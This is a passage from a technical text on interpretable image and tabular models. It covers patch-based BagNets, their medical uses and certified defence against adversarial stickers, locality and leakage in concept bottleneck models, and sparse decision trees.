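Faces are easy to align, and they move in known places. Researchers describe expressions by action units, small muscle movements such as raising the inner eyebrows or pulling up the corners of the lips. *Deep Region and Multi-label Learning for Facial Action Unit Detection* (Zhao, Chu and Zhang, 2016) proposed a "region layer" for detecting them. An ordinary convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. The region layer divides the first layer's 160 by 160 output into an 8 by 8 grid of cells and learns separate filters for each cell. Each cell holds 20 by 20 values, each computed from 11 by 11 pixels, so the cell's output depends on only 30 by 30 pixels of the face.

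The restriction ends there because the later layers mix all the cells, much as the shared LSTM mixes the variables in the channel-wise model. For example, the gradient map for the cheek raiser was strongest at the centre of the mouth, which is a useful clue because cheeks and lip corners often rise together in a smile. The region layer improved predictions modestly, raising the average F1 score from 47.0 to 48.3 on one set of videos and from 23.1 to 26.7 on another.

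*Action Unit Detection with Region Adaptation, Multi-Labeling Learning and Optimal Temporal Fusing* describes a stricter design that crops regions of interest from the face and gives each its own convolutional network. But if software first has to find the eyes and mouth, the position of each crop depends on the rest of the face.

### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built classifiers that need no alignment. They named these classifiers BagNets after older "bag-of-features" models, which count how often certain small visual patterns occur in an image and ignore where they are.

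BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network whose last units have receptive fields larger than the whole image. BagNets keep the fields small by replacing most of the 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which combine the values at a single location and so do not widen the field. Each remaining 3-by-3 filter widens it by two steps, where a step is the distance in pixels between neighbouring units in the layer below. With steps of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels, the field grows from one pixel to 3, 5, 9, 17 and 33 pixels across. BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33 stop at the last three of these sizes.

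The network computes 2,048 numbers for each patch, and a weighted sum of them gives the patch's score for each class. The model then averages over the patches. If e1(c), …, eN(c) are the scores of the N patches for class c,

score(c) = (e1(c) + e2(c) + … + eN(c)) / N

and the class with the highest average wins. Patches start 8 pixels apart and overlap, so a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 26 × 26 = 676 scores per class in BagNet-17.

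A heat map of these patch scores accounts exactly for the class score, because nothing else enters the sum. The choice between two classes depends on the difference between their maps. BagNet-33 classified one photograph of a cleaver as "Granny Smith", a green apple. The three patches that contributed most to this result showed the edges of green cucumber slices, which look like the edge of an apple when the rest of the picture is hidden.

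Brendel and Bethge trained the models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the model's five highest-scoring ones for 87.6% of the test images. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as for AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular in 2012. VGG-16, an unrestricted network from 2014, reached 90.1%. Counting only the first choice makes the cost look larger. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, measured 56.5% for BagNet-17 and 76.1% for ResNet-50. On an easier subset with ten classes, they measured all three patch sizes:

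| Network | Width of the receptive field | Accuracy, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 pixels | 92.5% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 pixels | 95.9% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 pixels | 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 pixels | 99.6% |

BagNets are also slower. They process about 155 images a second, against 570 for ResNet-50, because they keep more locations in their later layers.

### Whether ordinary networks work the same way

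If small patches are enough to classify most photographs, unrestricted networks may rely on them too. In one of several tests of this idea, Brendel and Bethge scrambled images with a texture-synthesis algorithm, which keeps local patterns but destroys overall shapes. People find such images hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. This result may overstate how similar VGG-16 is to a patch-based classifier, because the algorithm matches statistics of a network's hidden layers. The algorithm doesn't work with ResNets.

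Another test covered up square pieces of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, covering pieces that are far enough apart has the same effect as the sum of covering each one alone. This was nearly true in VGG-16 for pieces more than about 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between pieces.

The researchers also used BagNet heat maps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. Hiding the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that BagNet-17 ranked as most important, about an eighth of the image, lowered ResNet-50's average confidence in its answer to 0.26. Hiding the squares ranked highest by attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 itself left its confidence between 0.38 and 0.55. So the two networks depend on many of the same parts of the image. But when the squares ranked highest by BagNet-17 were hidden,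 the deeper ResNet-152 kept a confidence of 0.37, compared with 0.15 for VGG-16. The evidence for a shared strategy is therefore strongest for VGG-16 and weaker for the newer networks.

### What an average of patches leaves out

A BagNet is an additive model whose input subsets are image patches, so its scores cannot include an interaction between pixels too far apart to share a patch. It cannot, for instance, require a frame between two wheels when scoring an image as a bicycle. Brendel and Bethge give the example of an image containing only five loose wheels, which would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

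It also ignores position, because every patch goes through the same network. A patch showing an eyebrow gets the same score at the bottom of the image as at the top. Separate filters for fixed regions can take position into account, which helps when the images are aligned.

The size of the patch scores matters little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each patch score in BagNet-33 with 1 if it exceeded a cut-off and 0 otherwise, top-five accuracy fell by only 3 to 4 points at the best cut-offs. The model then counts how many patches contain evidence for each class, much like the hospital checklist.

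### Small lesions in the retina

Averaging patches suits a disease that appears as small, scattered spots. Diabetic retinopathy, a common cause of blindness, begins with small bleeds and tiny bulges in the retina's blood vessels. In *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading*, Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) adapted BagNet-33 to detect the disease in photographs of the retina.

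An ordinary BagNet gave many healthy patches positive scores, which made its maps hard to check. Djoumessi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective, equal to the sum of the absolute values of all the patch scores multiplied by a constant. This pushes most scores towards zero. Each score still depends only on the pixels in its patch, and the penalty discourages the network from using many patches without setting a maximum. On 15 photographs in which an eye doctor had marked the lesions, 79% of the patches with positive scores contained a marked lesion, up from 22% without the penalty.

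The task was to detect disease serious enough for referral:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Share of cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.2% | 0.960 | 81.0% |
| BagNet without penalty | 93.6% | 0.957 | 77.9% |
| Sparse BagNet | 92.8% | 0.937 | 75.0% |

When the models had to assign one of five grades of severity, the sparse BagNet's overall accuracy was close to ResNet-50's (85.0% against 86.2%), but it identified none of the grade 3 images and only 22% of the grade 4 images. Djoumessi and colleagues suggest that the design is unsuited to the larger lesions in these grades. Small patches cannot be the whole explanation, because the BagNet without the penalty used the same 33-pixel patches and identified 52% of grade 3 and 43% of grade 4. The penalty probably led training to sacrifice accuracy on these grades, which together made up only about 4% of the images.

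### Six eye doctors with and without highlights

Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, trained a sparse BagNet to detect even mild retinopathy and tested whether its maps help clinicians. On images from the same source as the training data, the BagNet had an accuracy of 90.6% and an AUC of 0.904, compared with 91.4% and 0.935 for ResNet-50. On ten other datasets, each model had higher accuracy on five, and ResNet-50 had a higher AUC on six.

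Six ophthalmologists then judged 60 photographs in each of three conditions. In the first they worked alone, in the second they saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and in the third they also saw up to twelve boxes around the highest-scoring patches.

| Condition | Accuracy | Accuracy on mild disease | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 61.1% | 48.3% | 15.2 s |
| With the prediction | 75.8% | 61.7% | 15.9 s |
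| With the prediction and highlights | 78.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 s |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the prediction. The highlights added 2.8 points overall and 11.6 on mild disease, but the second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The researchers chose the images so that the model was right on exactly 75%, which means the assisted doctors were hardly more accurate than the model alone. The clearest effect of the highlights was to cut the doctors' time by about a quarter, though practice may explain some of this if the doctors completed the conditions in that order.

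On the images that the model misclassified, the study found no significant change in the doctors' accuracy, and the authors concluded that the model's errors did no harm. But there were only 15 such images per condition, or 90 judgements across the six doctors, so a drop of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The highlights on misclassified images also weren't always baseless. When two clinicians examined 30 healthy images that the model had confidently called diseased, they found that the boxes typically contained real abnormalities, though too few or too slight for a diagnosis.

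Three of the six readers were also authors. No condition used highlights from an unrestricted network, so the study cannot show whether exact maps help more than ordinary saliency maps. There is indirect evidence that they would. In images with marked lesions, 94% of the sparse BagNet's boxes contained a lesion, compared with 66% of boxes from the better of two saliency methods applied to ResNet-50.

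### Larger patches and exact sums without a limit

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cuts each chest X-ray into an 8-by-8 grid of separate squares, each 64 pixels wide, applies the same network to every square and averages the scores. Its average AUC over 14 findings was 0.902, compared with 0.911 for the same network applied to the whole image. The loss was largest for pneumonia, and larger patches reduced it. Wienholt and colleagues warn that the design cannot handle diagnoses that depend on combining signs from distant parts of the image, such as congestion, which often involves an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs.

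In 48.5% of cases, the highest point of the map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 37.6% for Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, and 81.4% for a radiologist. With a saliency map, a miss may be due to an error in the map or in the model. This map is exact, so a miss means that the model's strongest evidence was elsewhere. In one X-ray that the model wrongly labelled as a collapsed lung, the high scores lay along a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. A bias that affects the whole image, such as the contrast typical of one manufacturer's scanner, would be much harder to spot because it changes all the patches alike.

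An exact sum does not require small patches. Any network that ends by averaging over locations and then taking a weighted sum can be rewritten as an average of location scores, because the order of these two steps does not affect the result. Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, trained ordinary networks in this form, and accuracy on three medical datasets stayed within about one point of the originals. Their *TTE-CAM* (2026) rewrote ResNet-50 networks that were already trained. Accuracy did not change, and the maps were identical to those of class activation mapping, an older saliency method.

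These maps show exactly how the location scores add up, but not which pixels produced each score. With a receptive field 483 pixels wide, a high score over the left lung could be due to a marker at the edge of the image. Xiang and colleagues note that in practice a unit responds mostly to the centre of its field, so the maps may be roughly right, but only a BagNet guarantees that each score comes from a small patch at its location.

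Transformers raise the same difficulty because their layers exchange information between patches. *SAP-ViT* (2026) splits a transformer's class score into one term per patch, but it can trace those terms back to the original image only approximately. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds transformer layers to a BagNet to capture relationships across the retina. The added layers address a weakness of BagNets, but they again allow a local score to depend on distant patches.

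### A limit on the damage from a sticker

The guarantee is also useful for security. An attacker can fool an image classifier by placing a small, specially designed sticker in the scene. Xiang and colleagues found that a square covering 3% of the pixels made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.9% of ImageNet photographs. In a BagNet, such a sticker can change only the scores of the patches that overlap it.

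Let p be the width of the sticker, r the width of the receptive field and s the distance between neighbouring patches, all in pixels. Along one dimension, a patch overlaps the sticker only if it starts at one of p + r − 1 positions. Since patches start s pixels apart, the sticker can affect at most

(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up,

patches in each dimension. A sticker 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of a standard image. For BagNet-17, r is 17 and s is 8, so the limit is (32 + 17 − 1) / 8 = 6. At most 6 × 6 = 36 of the 676 scores can change, or about 5%. For BagNet-33 the limit is 8 × 8 = 64 scores. In ResNet-50, every location score can change.

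This limits how many scores change, but not how much each one changes. Suppose the correct class leads another by 2 points on average. To reverse the order, an attacker has to shift the difference between the two classes by 676 × 2 / 36, or about 38 points, in each of the 36 affected patches, and a plain average allows shifts that large. A count would not, because each item can add at most 1. In the hospital checklist, corrupting the whole heart-rate series could change only two of the twenty concepts, so the count could change by at most 2.

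Xiang and colleagues remove suspicious scores. For each class, their method sets negative scores to zero, finds the 6-by-6 block with the highest total, and leaves it out of the sum. If an attacker raises the scores under the sticker too far, the method discards them. On the ten-class images, BagNet-17 with this defence was 95.0% accurate, and for 86.7% of the images the researchers could prove that no sticker of this size, wherever placed, would change the model's correct answer. On the full ImageNet, they could prove this for only 26.0% of the images.

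The best patch size is a compromise, because with smaller patches a sticker affects fewer scores, but the model is less accurate even without a sticker. The provable share was 82.8% with 9-pixel patches and 86.0% with 33-pixel patches.

### Where the evidence is and what it is

A patch score, like a heart-rate concept, has known inputs but no known meaning, so it shows where in the image the evidence is but not what that evidence is. A 33-by-33 colour patch still contains 3,267 numbers, and Wienholt and colleagues describe the inside of each patch classifier as a black box.

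People usually try to work out what the network responds to by looking at the patches with the highest scores. Brendel and Bethge found that the top patches for the tench, a large fish, often showed fingers against a green background, because anglers like to pose with their catch. "Fingers" is their interpretation, and the network may have responded to skin colour next to green. Such an interpretation is easy to test because the score depends only on the patch. A researcher can change the colour or shape of the fingers and recompute the score without having to consider the rest of the photograph.

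*This actually looks like that* (2024) introduces Proto-BagNets, networks that compare 33-pixel patches of a retinal scan with ten learned examples, five for each class, and classify the scan by the similarities. They detected drusen, which are fatty deposits under the retina, about as well as standard networks. An explanation consists of a patch and the example it resembles. Brendel and Bethge had objected that, in earlier models of this kind, two patches could be close in the network's internal representation without sharing anything a person would recognise. Limiting the patch size prevents the rest of the scan from influencing the comparison, but a person still has to work out what the patch and the example have in common.

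## Named concepts tied to parts of an image

The concepts in a concept bottleneck model have names, unlike the scores a BagNet computes from individual patches, but each concept can use the whole image. Raman and colleagues tested whether concept bottleneck models predict a concept from the part of the image that its name refers to, and found little sign of this on bird photographs. Several models from 2025 and 2026 are designed to tie each named concept to its part. Some of them find the right part much more often, but none guarantees that pixels outside the part have no effect.

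### Three tests of locality

Let gj(x) be the predicted probability that image x has concept j, and let Lj(x) be the region that shows the concept. Each of Raman and colleagues' measures compares gj(x) with the predicted probability for a changed version of x.

Locality leakage, as before, uses the most damaging change outside the region:

leakage = average over j of the largest |gj(x′) − gj(x)|, where x′ matches x inside Lj(x)

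Locality intervention replaces the image with a real one in which the concept has the same true value:

intervention = average over j of the largest |gj(x′) − gj(x)|, where x′ is a real image with the same value of concept j

Locality masking covers a region with black. If Mi(x) is the image with the region of concept i covered, then

relevant masking = average over j of |gj(Mj(x)) − gj(x)|
irrelevant masking = average over j and i of |gj(Mi(x)) − gj(x)|, where the regions of i and j do not overlap

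If a model's concept predictions are local, covering the tail should change the predicted tail colour a lot, and covering the head should not change it at all.

Raman and colleagues compared deep and shallow networks with the same number of weights, or with receptive fields of the same size. The seven-layer networks, which leaked most on the images of triangles and squares, still had a leakage of 1.0. Narrow receptive fields cannot prevent leakage if later layers combine all the positions again, as they must have done here.

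For photographs, they used two datasets. CUB covers 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, and COCO shows everyday scenes, with ten kinds of object as concepts. They also tried two newer designs, the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one score, and the probabilistic concept bottleneck model, which also represents the uncertainty in that list.

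| Images | Model | Leakage | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Concept bottleneck | not measured | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Everyday scenes | Concept bottleneck | not measured | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Shapes | Concept bottleneck, seven layers | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding | 0.724 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | Probabilistic | 0.635 | 0.384 | 0.329 |

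In the bird images, covering the relevant part changed a prediction barely more than covering an unrelated part. In the everyday scenes, covering the relevant object changed a prediction about one and a half times as much as covering an unrelated one.

The results for the shapes are harder to interpret, because the seven-layer network is the worst of the three by leakage and the best by masking. Its relevant masking of 0.5 is what an ideal extractor would score. When the shape is covered, this extractor has to output the same probability p for squares and triangles. If it correctly output 1 for half of the images and 0 for the other half before the shape was covered, the average change is ½(1 − p) + ½p = ½, whatever p is.

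The two measures can disagree because the definition of leakage allows any pixel values. Suppose the probability of a concept is σ(5 − 0.01u), where σ is the sigmoid function and u is the brightness of one background pixel, normally between 0 and 1. On every ordinary image the probability is about 0.993. Setting u to 1,000 lowers it to 0.007, so leakage is close to 1 even though the pixel has almost no influence in practice. Leakage therefore shows whether a concept depends on outside pixels at all, rather than how much. Raman and colleagues also ran a version that penalised large changes to the image. Leakage fell as the penalty grew, but they still found slightly altered images that reversed a prediction.

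Masking has a different weakness. It creates unrealistic images, and a network may respond to the black disc itself, for instance by treating it as black plumage. Raman and colleagues repeated the test with the average colour of the training images instead of black. The pattern was the same, and covering the belly changed predictions about the back by about 0.10. The scores can also be small even when a network depends on the relevant part. If a concept holds in one image out of five, and the network outputs "no" whenever it cannot see the part, relevant masking is only 0.2. The striking result for the birds is therefore that the two figures are nearly equal, not that they are small. Similarly, the probabilistic model's scores on the birds, 0.008 and 0.007, are no evidence of locality, because its predictions barely changed whichever part was covered.

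Other methods support the same conclusion. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), saliency maps for concepts such as bill shape and wing pattern consistently fell outside the named part. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) avoid masking because it can introduce artefacts. They measure the share of a concept's attribution that falls inside the marked region, and they test models on synthetic images in which one attribute of a bird has been replaced. They too found that accurate concept predictions often go with weak localisation. Attribution and masking have different problems, so their agreement strengthens the conclusion.

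Stopping training early, like weight decay and adversarial training, reduced leakage only when it also reduced accuracy. In that test, networks that trained long enough to predict all the concepts perfectly had a leakage of at least 0.9. More varied training data did improve the intervention measure. When the data contained half of the original combinations of concepts instead of a quarter, this measure fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for the photographs.

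That improvement is weak evidence of locality. Two birds with the same tail colour still have different tails, so the intervention measure mixes changes inside the region with changes outside it. A network that always predicted the tail colour correctly from the head would get a perfect score of 0. Removing combinations also removed training images, so part of the benefit may come from having more data.

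### When the wrong part predicts the right label

An extractor can be accurate without using the right part if concepts tend to occur together. Raman and colleagues put this into a theorem. Suppose that a network already predicts some concepts perfectly, and that s rules connect them to a further concept, such as "if the belly is white, the tail is white". Each rule applies to at least a share β of the images, and when it applies it is right with probability at least 1 − α. Then, according to the theorem, some predictor that uses only the other concepts has an error of at most

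α + (1 − β)^s

The predictor goes through the rules in order and gives the answer of the first one that applies. It can be wrong because that rule is wrong, which accounts for α, or because no rule applies, which accounts for the other term. With four rules that each apply to half of the images and are right 95% of the time, the bound is 0.05 + 0.5⁴, or about 11%. A network could then predict tail colour with about 89% accuracy without using any pixels of the tail.

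The proof multiplies the chances that the individual rules do not apply, as if these events were independent. It also assumes that a rule stays as reliable when the earlier rules do not apply. Neither condition appears in the theorem, which can fail without them. Suppose four known concepts always have the same value as each other, hold in half of the images, and always imply a white tail. When they don't hold, half of the tails are white. Every rule is perfectly reliable, so α is 0 and the bound is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But none of the rules applies to the other half of the images, where any guess is wrong half the time, so the true error is 25%.

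The general point still holds, because strongly correlated concepts do let a network be accurate for the wrong reason. However, the theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training will find it. Correlation is also not necessary, since the networks depended on the wrong positions even though the shapes were independent.

Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) give an early example of correlation misleading a network in *Comprehensible Convolutional Neural Networks via Guided Concept Learning*. They trained each filter in one layer to detect a phrase from descriptions of the images. The filter for "red leg" responded to a white patch, because most of the training birds with red legs also had one. They then added training terms that matched visual features to the words and contrasted images with and without a feature. The share of filters that matched their phrases rose from 78.8%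 to 84.1%.

The usual labels for CUB make the problem worse. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so anything that identifies the species also predicts its tail colour. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) shows the effect on a model that scores 33-by-33-pixel patches, as a BagNet does, and keeps the highest score for each concept. With one set of labels per species, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head, the part that best distinguishes the species. The highest-scoring patch was near the right part 4.4 times as often for head concepts as for body concepts. With separate labels for each photograph, these rates were more even.

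This model strictly limits which inputs each patch score can use, but training determines which patch is selected. The selected patch can therefore be small and still show the wrong body part. To tie "white tail" to the tail, a designer has to restrict the patch's location as well as its size.

### A concept can leak the answer from inside its own region

Locality concerns which pixels affect a concept, while concept leakage concerns the information that the concept's value passes to the head. A concept leaks when its predicted value carries more information about the final answer than its true value does. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and distinguishes it from inter-concept leakage, in which the predicted value carries extra information about other concepts.

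In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed how easily soft concepts leak information. They removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to decide from the first network's two output probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. The true concept values are useless for this, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

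The extra information lies in small differences between probabilities. The first network gives some digits a slightly higher probability of "is a 4" than others, depending on how they are drawn, and the second network can use these differences. Joint training was already a suspected cause of leakage in earlier work, but here the concept network never received any information about odd and even.

Joint training can make leakage much stronger. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model to predict whether at least two of three independently generated numbers were positive, with concepts for the signs of only two of them. Those two signs determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer depends on the third number. A predictor that uses only the two signs therefore gives the same score to half of the positive cases and half of the negative ones. A quarter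 of all positive–negative pairs are ties, each of which counts as half right, so the best possible AUC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. The jointly trained model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third number.

Restricting the inputs would block that route if each number came from a separate measurement, but a concept's score could still carry other information from its own region. Suppose that two equally common species both have white tails, forked in one and rounded in the other. An extractor that receives only the tail outputs 0.95 for the forked tail and 0.80 for the rounded one. Both predictions of "white tail" are correct, yet the head can separate the species with a threshold of 0.9.

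Alshami and colleagues use a measure that makes this precise:

concept leakage = I(predicted concept; answer) / H(answer) − I(true concept; answer) / H(answer), or 0 if this is negative

H is the uncertainty about the answer, here 1 bit, and I is how much of it a concept removes. The true concept is the same for both species, so it removes none of the uncertainty, while the score removes all of it. Concept leakage is therefore 1, the maximum, and locality leakage is 0. Conversely, if a network always deduces tail colour correctly from the belly and passes it on as a plain yes or no, concept leakage is 0 even though the network uses the wrong part of the image.

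Measurements on real models also show that low locality leakage does not ensure low concept leakage. The probabilistic model had the lowest locality leakage in Raman and colleagues' comparison, but in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) its concept leakage was 0.108, about twice the 0.052 of an ordinary concept bottleneck model. The two papers used different data, and the second paper's result comes from a single training run, so only the general contrast is informative.

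Rounding each concept to yes or no removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the true concepts give no information about the answer. Models with soft concepts were still highly accurate, but rounding the concepts reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about an image. Alshami and colleagues also report that models with yes-or-no concepts are often less accurate and harder to train.

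### Four attempts to keep a concept near its part

The models from 2025 and 2026 tie concepts to parts of an image in different ways. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to the training objective. *Catch Your Concepts* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask that gradually shrinks the area in which a concept may be active. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) computes a map for each concept and combines it with a summary of the whole image. The main idea of *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) is a fixed assignment of concepts to body parts.

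The table shows one localisation result for each paper. It compares the Jeon and Zhang models each with the best earlier model, and the Wan and Ramachandram models each with the same design without its localising component.

| Model | Localisation measure | Comparison | New model | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | Highlighted area contains the marked part | 65.3% | 72.4% | 75.2% |
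| Wan and colleagues | Error relative to the marked part (lower is better) | 6.89 | 0.96 | 76.1% |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | Overlap with the marked region, on animals and vehicles | 17.1% | 16.2% | 60.9% |
| Ramachandram | Attention is strongest at the marked part | 8.0% | 70.4% | 88.9% |

The accuracies depend mostly on the pretrained networks. Ramachandram used DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, while Wan and colleagues used the small ResNet-18. Within each paper, localisation reduced accuracy only slightly. An ordinary ResNet-18 was 76.7% accurate on the birds, 0.6 points more than Wan and colleagues' model, but on ImageNet the gap was 2.8 points.

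**The training penalty.** Jeon and colleagues use no human concept labels. A language model proposes concepts such as "black beak", and CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, estimates which concepts fit each patch of an image. The model being trained uses these estimates to learn a typical visual pattern for each concept. The penalty then compares a map of how much each location contributes to the concept's score with a map of how closely each location resembles that pattern. Like the TANGOS penalties, it applies only during training, so it is a soft restriction.

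The localisation score in the table gives this model an advantage because it uses Grad-CAM maps, and Grad-CAM computes almost the same contributions that the penalty adjusts. A fairer test is to hide the part. When Jeon and colleagues blacked out the box around each part, the concept's score kept 79% of its value on average, compared with 87% and 90% for two earlier models. The new model therefore depends more on the right part, but most of the score remains without it.

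**The shrinking mask.** Wan and colleagues' network produces a grid of activations for each concept. The method finds the highest value in the grid, at position (a, b), and multiplies the value at every position (u, v) by

exp(−((u − a)² + (v − b)²) / (2σ²))

The factor is 1 at the peak, 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.01 at 3σ. Training begins without a mask, then adds one with a large σ and reduces σ, so that each concept ends up active in one small area. An extra term in the objective pulls the unmasked activations towards the masked ones.

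This controls how widely a concept spreads, but not where it is. If the network detects tail colour from the head, the mask will centre on the head. The large fall in error also overstates the gain in correct placement. The measure counts all activity away from the marked part, so removing stray activity lowers the error even if the peak does not move. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can settle on the wrong feature when features are correlated, and that it does not suit concepts such as the background, which have no small region.

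In Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' model, a filter computes a map for each concept from the features at every location. An attention step then combines the maps with a comparison between the concept and a summary of the entire image. Because the summary directly affects the concept's score, the design does not restrict the concept's inputs, even at the level of features.

Their claim of better localisation depends on the measure. The standard measure, intersection over union, divides the overlap between the map and the true region by the total area that either covers. On this, the model did slightly worse than the best earlier one. The paper also introduces a "compact" version, which divides the overlap by the area of the map alone, and on this the new model led by 44.6% to 39.3%. The compact version favours small maps. If a wing covers 100 cells, a map of 20 cells inside it scores 20% on the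 standard measure and 100% on the compact one. A map of 100 cells, 60 of them on the wing, scores 43% and 60%. The comparison also uses the new model's own maps but Grad-CAM maps for the other models, so some of the difference may come from how the maps were made.

*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) later used another measure of localisation and found that, on five of six datasets, this model scored below every baseline trained on concept labels. The paper's own model, which learns from marked regions, scored highest on all six. For parts that cover less than 1% of the image, it found the right place 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other models. Its localisation score dropped sharply when the training terms that use marked regions were removed, even though the architecture stayed the same.

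### A fixed slot for every body part

Ramachandram's model comes closest to a hard restriction. DINOv3 divides an image into a grid of 32 by 32 patches and computes a list of 768 numbers for each. The model then computes a token for each of twelve body parts by taking a weighted average of these lists. An attention step produces the weights, which are positive and add up to 1. A fixed table assigns 293 concepts to the twelve tokens, so "black wing" uses only the wing token. The other 19 concepts, which describe the bird's overall size and shape, use a token for the whole bird.

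This assignment guarantees that changing the beak token cannot affect "black wing", however training turns out. But the wing token need not describe the wing. The attention step includes a term that favours patches near the part's usual position in a photograph, but patches farther away still count. The term initially multiplies the weight of a patch ten steps away by about 0.14.

The versions trained with and without marked part positions assign concepts to tokens in exactly the same way. Without the markings, the patch with the largest weight was within one patch of the right part in only 8.0% of cases. Adding a training term that pulls each token's attention towards the marked position raised this to 70.4%. Marking only 27 images, half a percent of the training set, was enough to reach 52.8%. Species accuracy also rose slightly, from 86.4% without markings to 88.9% with all of them.

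The concepts leaked information even when they were well localised. Ramachandram compared the usual joint training with freezing the concept extractors before training the head to recognise species. Joint training reached 89.0% accuracy and separate training only 77.1%, although the separately trained extractors ranked the concepts slightly better (an average AUC of 0.779 against 0.757). Randomly corrupting half of the concepts nearly destroyed the accuracy of the separately trained model but barely affected the jointly trained one. The jointly trained head must therefore have used information in the exact size of the scores, which a yes-or-no corruption leaves in place. Assigning each concept to a part determines which token the information passes through but does not limit that information to the named concept.

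### Why choosing a patch does not choose its pixels

Even if the tail token used only the patches on the tail, the tail concepts could still depend on the head, because DINOv3 has already mixed the patches. In each layer of a vision transformer, every patch's new features include a weighted sum of the features of all patches, so a tail patch's features can contain information from elsewhere in the image.

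A case with two patches shows the effect. Let t be a feature of the tail and h a feature of the head, and suppose that one layer replaces the tail's feature with

t′ = 0.9t + 0.1h

A concept extractor restricted to the tail patch receives t′. Covering the tail so that t = 0 leaves t′ = 0.1h, and multiplying by 10 recovers the head feature exactly. The extractor is strictly limited in which transformer features it can use, but its output can still depend on any pixel in the image.

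Deep convolutional networks have the same problem because their receptive fields are large, so the masks of Wan and colleagues and the maps of Jeon and colleagues also select features that can depend on distant pixels. Localisation scores measure where a map or an attention weight is highest, not how strong this dependence is. A better test would be to keep the tail's pixels, replace the rest of the bird with another species, and check whether the predicted tail colour changes.

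To strictly limit which pixels a concept can use, a designer has to impose the restriction before the network mixes information from different parts of the image. The designer can crop the part and process it with a separate network, block attention between parts in every layer of a transformer, or use a network with small receptive fields throughout, such as a BagNet. All three methods give up context that may help when the part is blurred or hidden. If a branch hides a bird's tail, for example, a network confined to the tail region cannot determine the tail's colour, but an unrestricted network can predict it reasonably well from the rest of the bird.

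Cropping also requires a way to find the part in each new photograph. The rest of the bird can therefore still affect the concept by shifting the box, as with the crops of faces. That influence is much narrower than access to every pixel, and a person can check it by looking at the box.

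## Decision trees that use few features

Each column in a table is already a separate quantity, usually with a name, so nobody has to find the right region first. Makhija and colleagues' focused models include decision trees that use only some of the columns. Several methods produce such trees, with different guarantees.

A designer can choose in advance which columns a decision tree may use by withholding the rest from the training algorithm. The designer can also give the algorithm the whole table but keep the tree small, so that the data determine which few columns it uses. A third option is to add up the outputs of many trees that use one or two columns each. The inputs to each tree are then known, although the whole model may use every column.

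Every split turns one leaf into two, so a tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits and uses at most L − 1 columns. A single prediction depends only on the columns tested along its path, so changing any other column doesn't affect it. A balanced tree with eight leaves can use up to seven columns, but each prediction depends on at most three.

### Searching for the best small tree

The standard algorithms, CART and C4.5, grow a tree from the top. At each node they choose the split that immediately best separates the outcomes, and they never revise it. This greedy search is fast but can miss good trees. Suppose the outcome is the XOR of two columns, so it is "yes" when exactly one of the two columns is "yes". Neither column predicts the outcome by itself, so a greedy algorithm will first split on any third column that happens to correlate slightly with the outcome, even though a tree that splits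 on the first column and then on the second would always be right.

Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, presented an algorithm, OSDT, that searches for the best tree as a whole. It minimises

error rate + λ × number of leaves,

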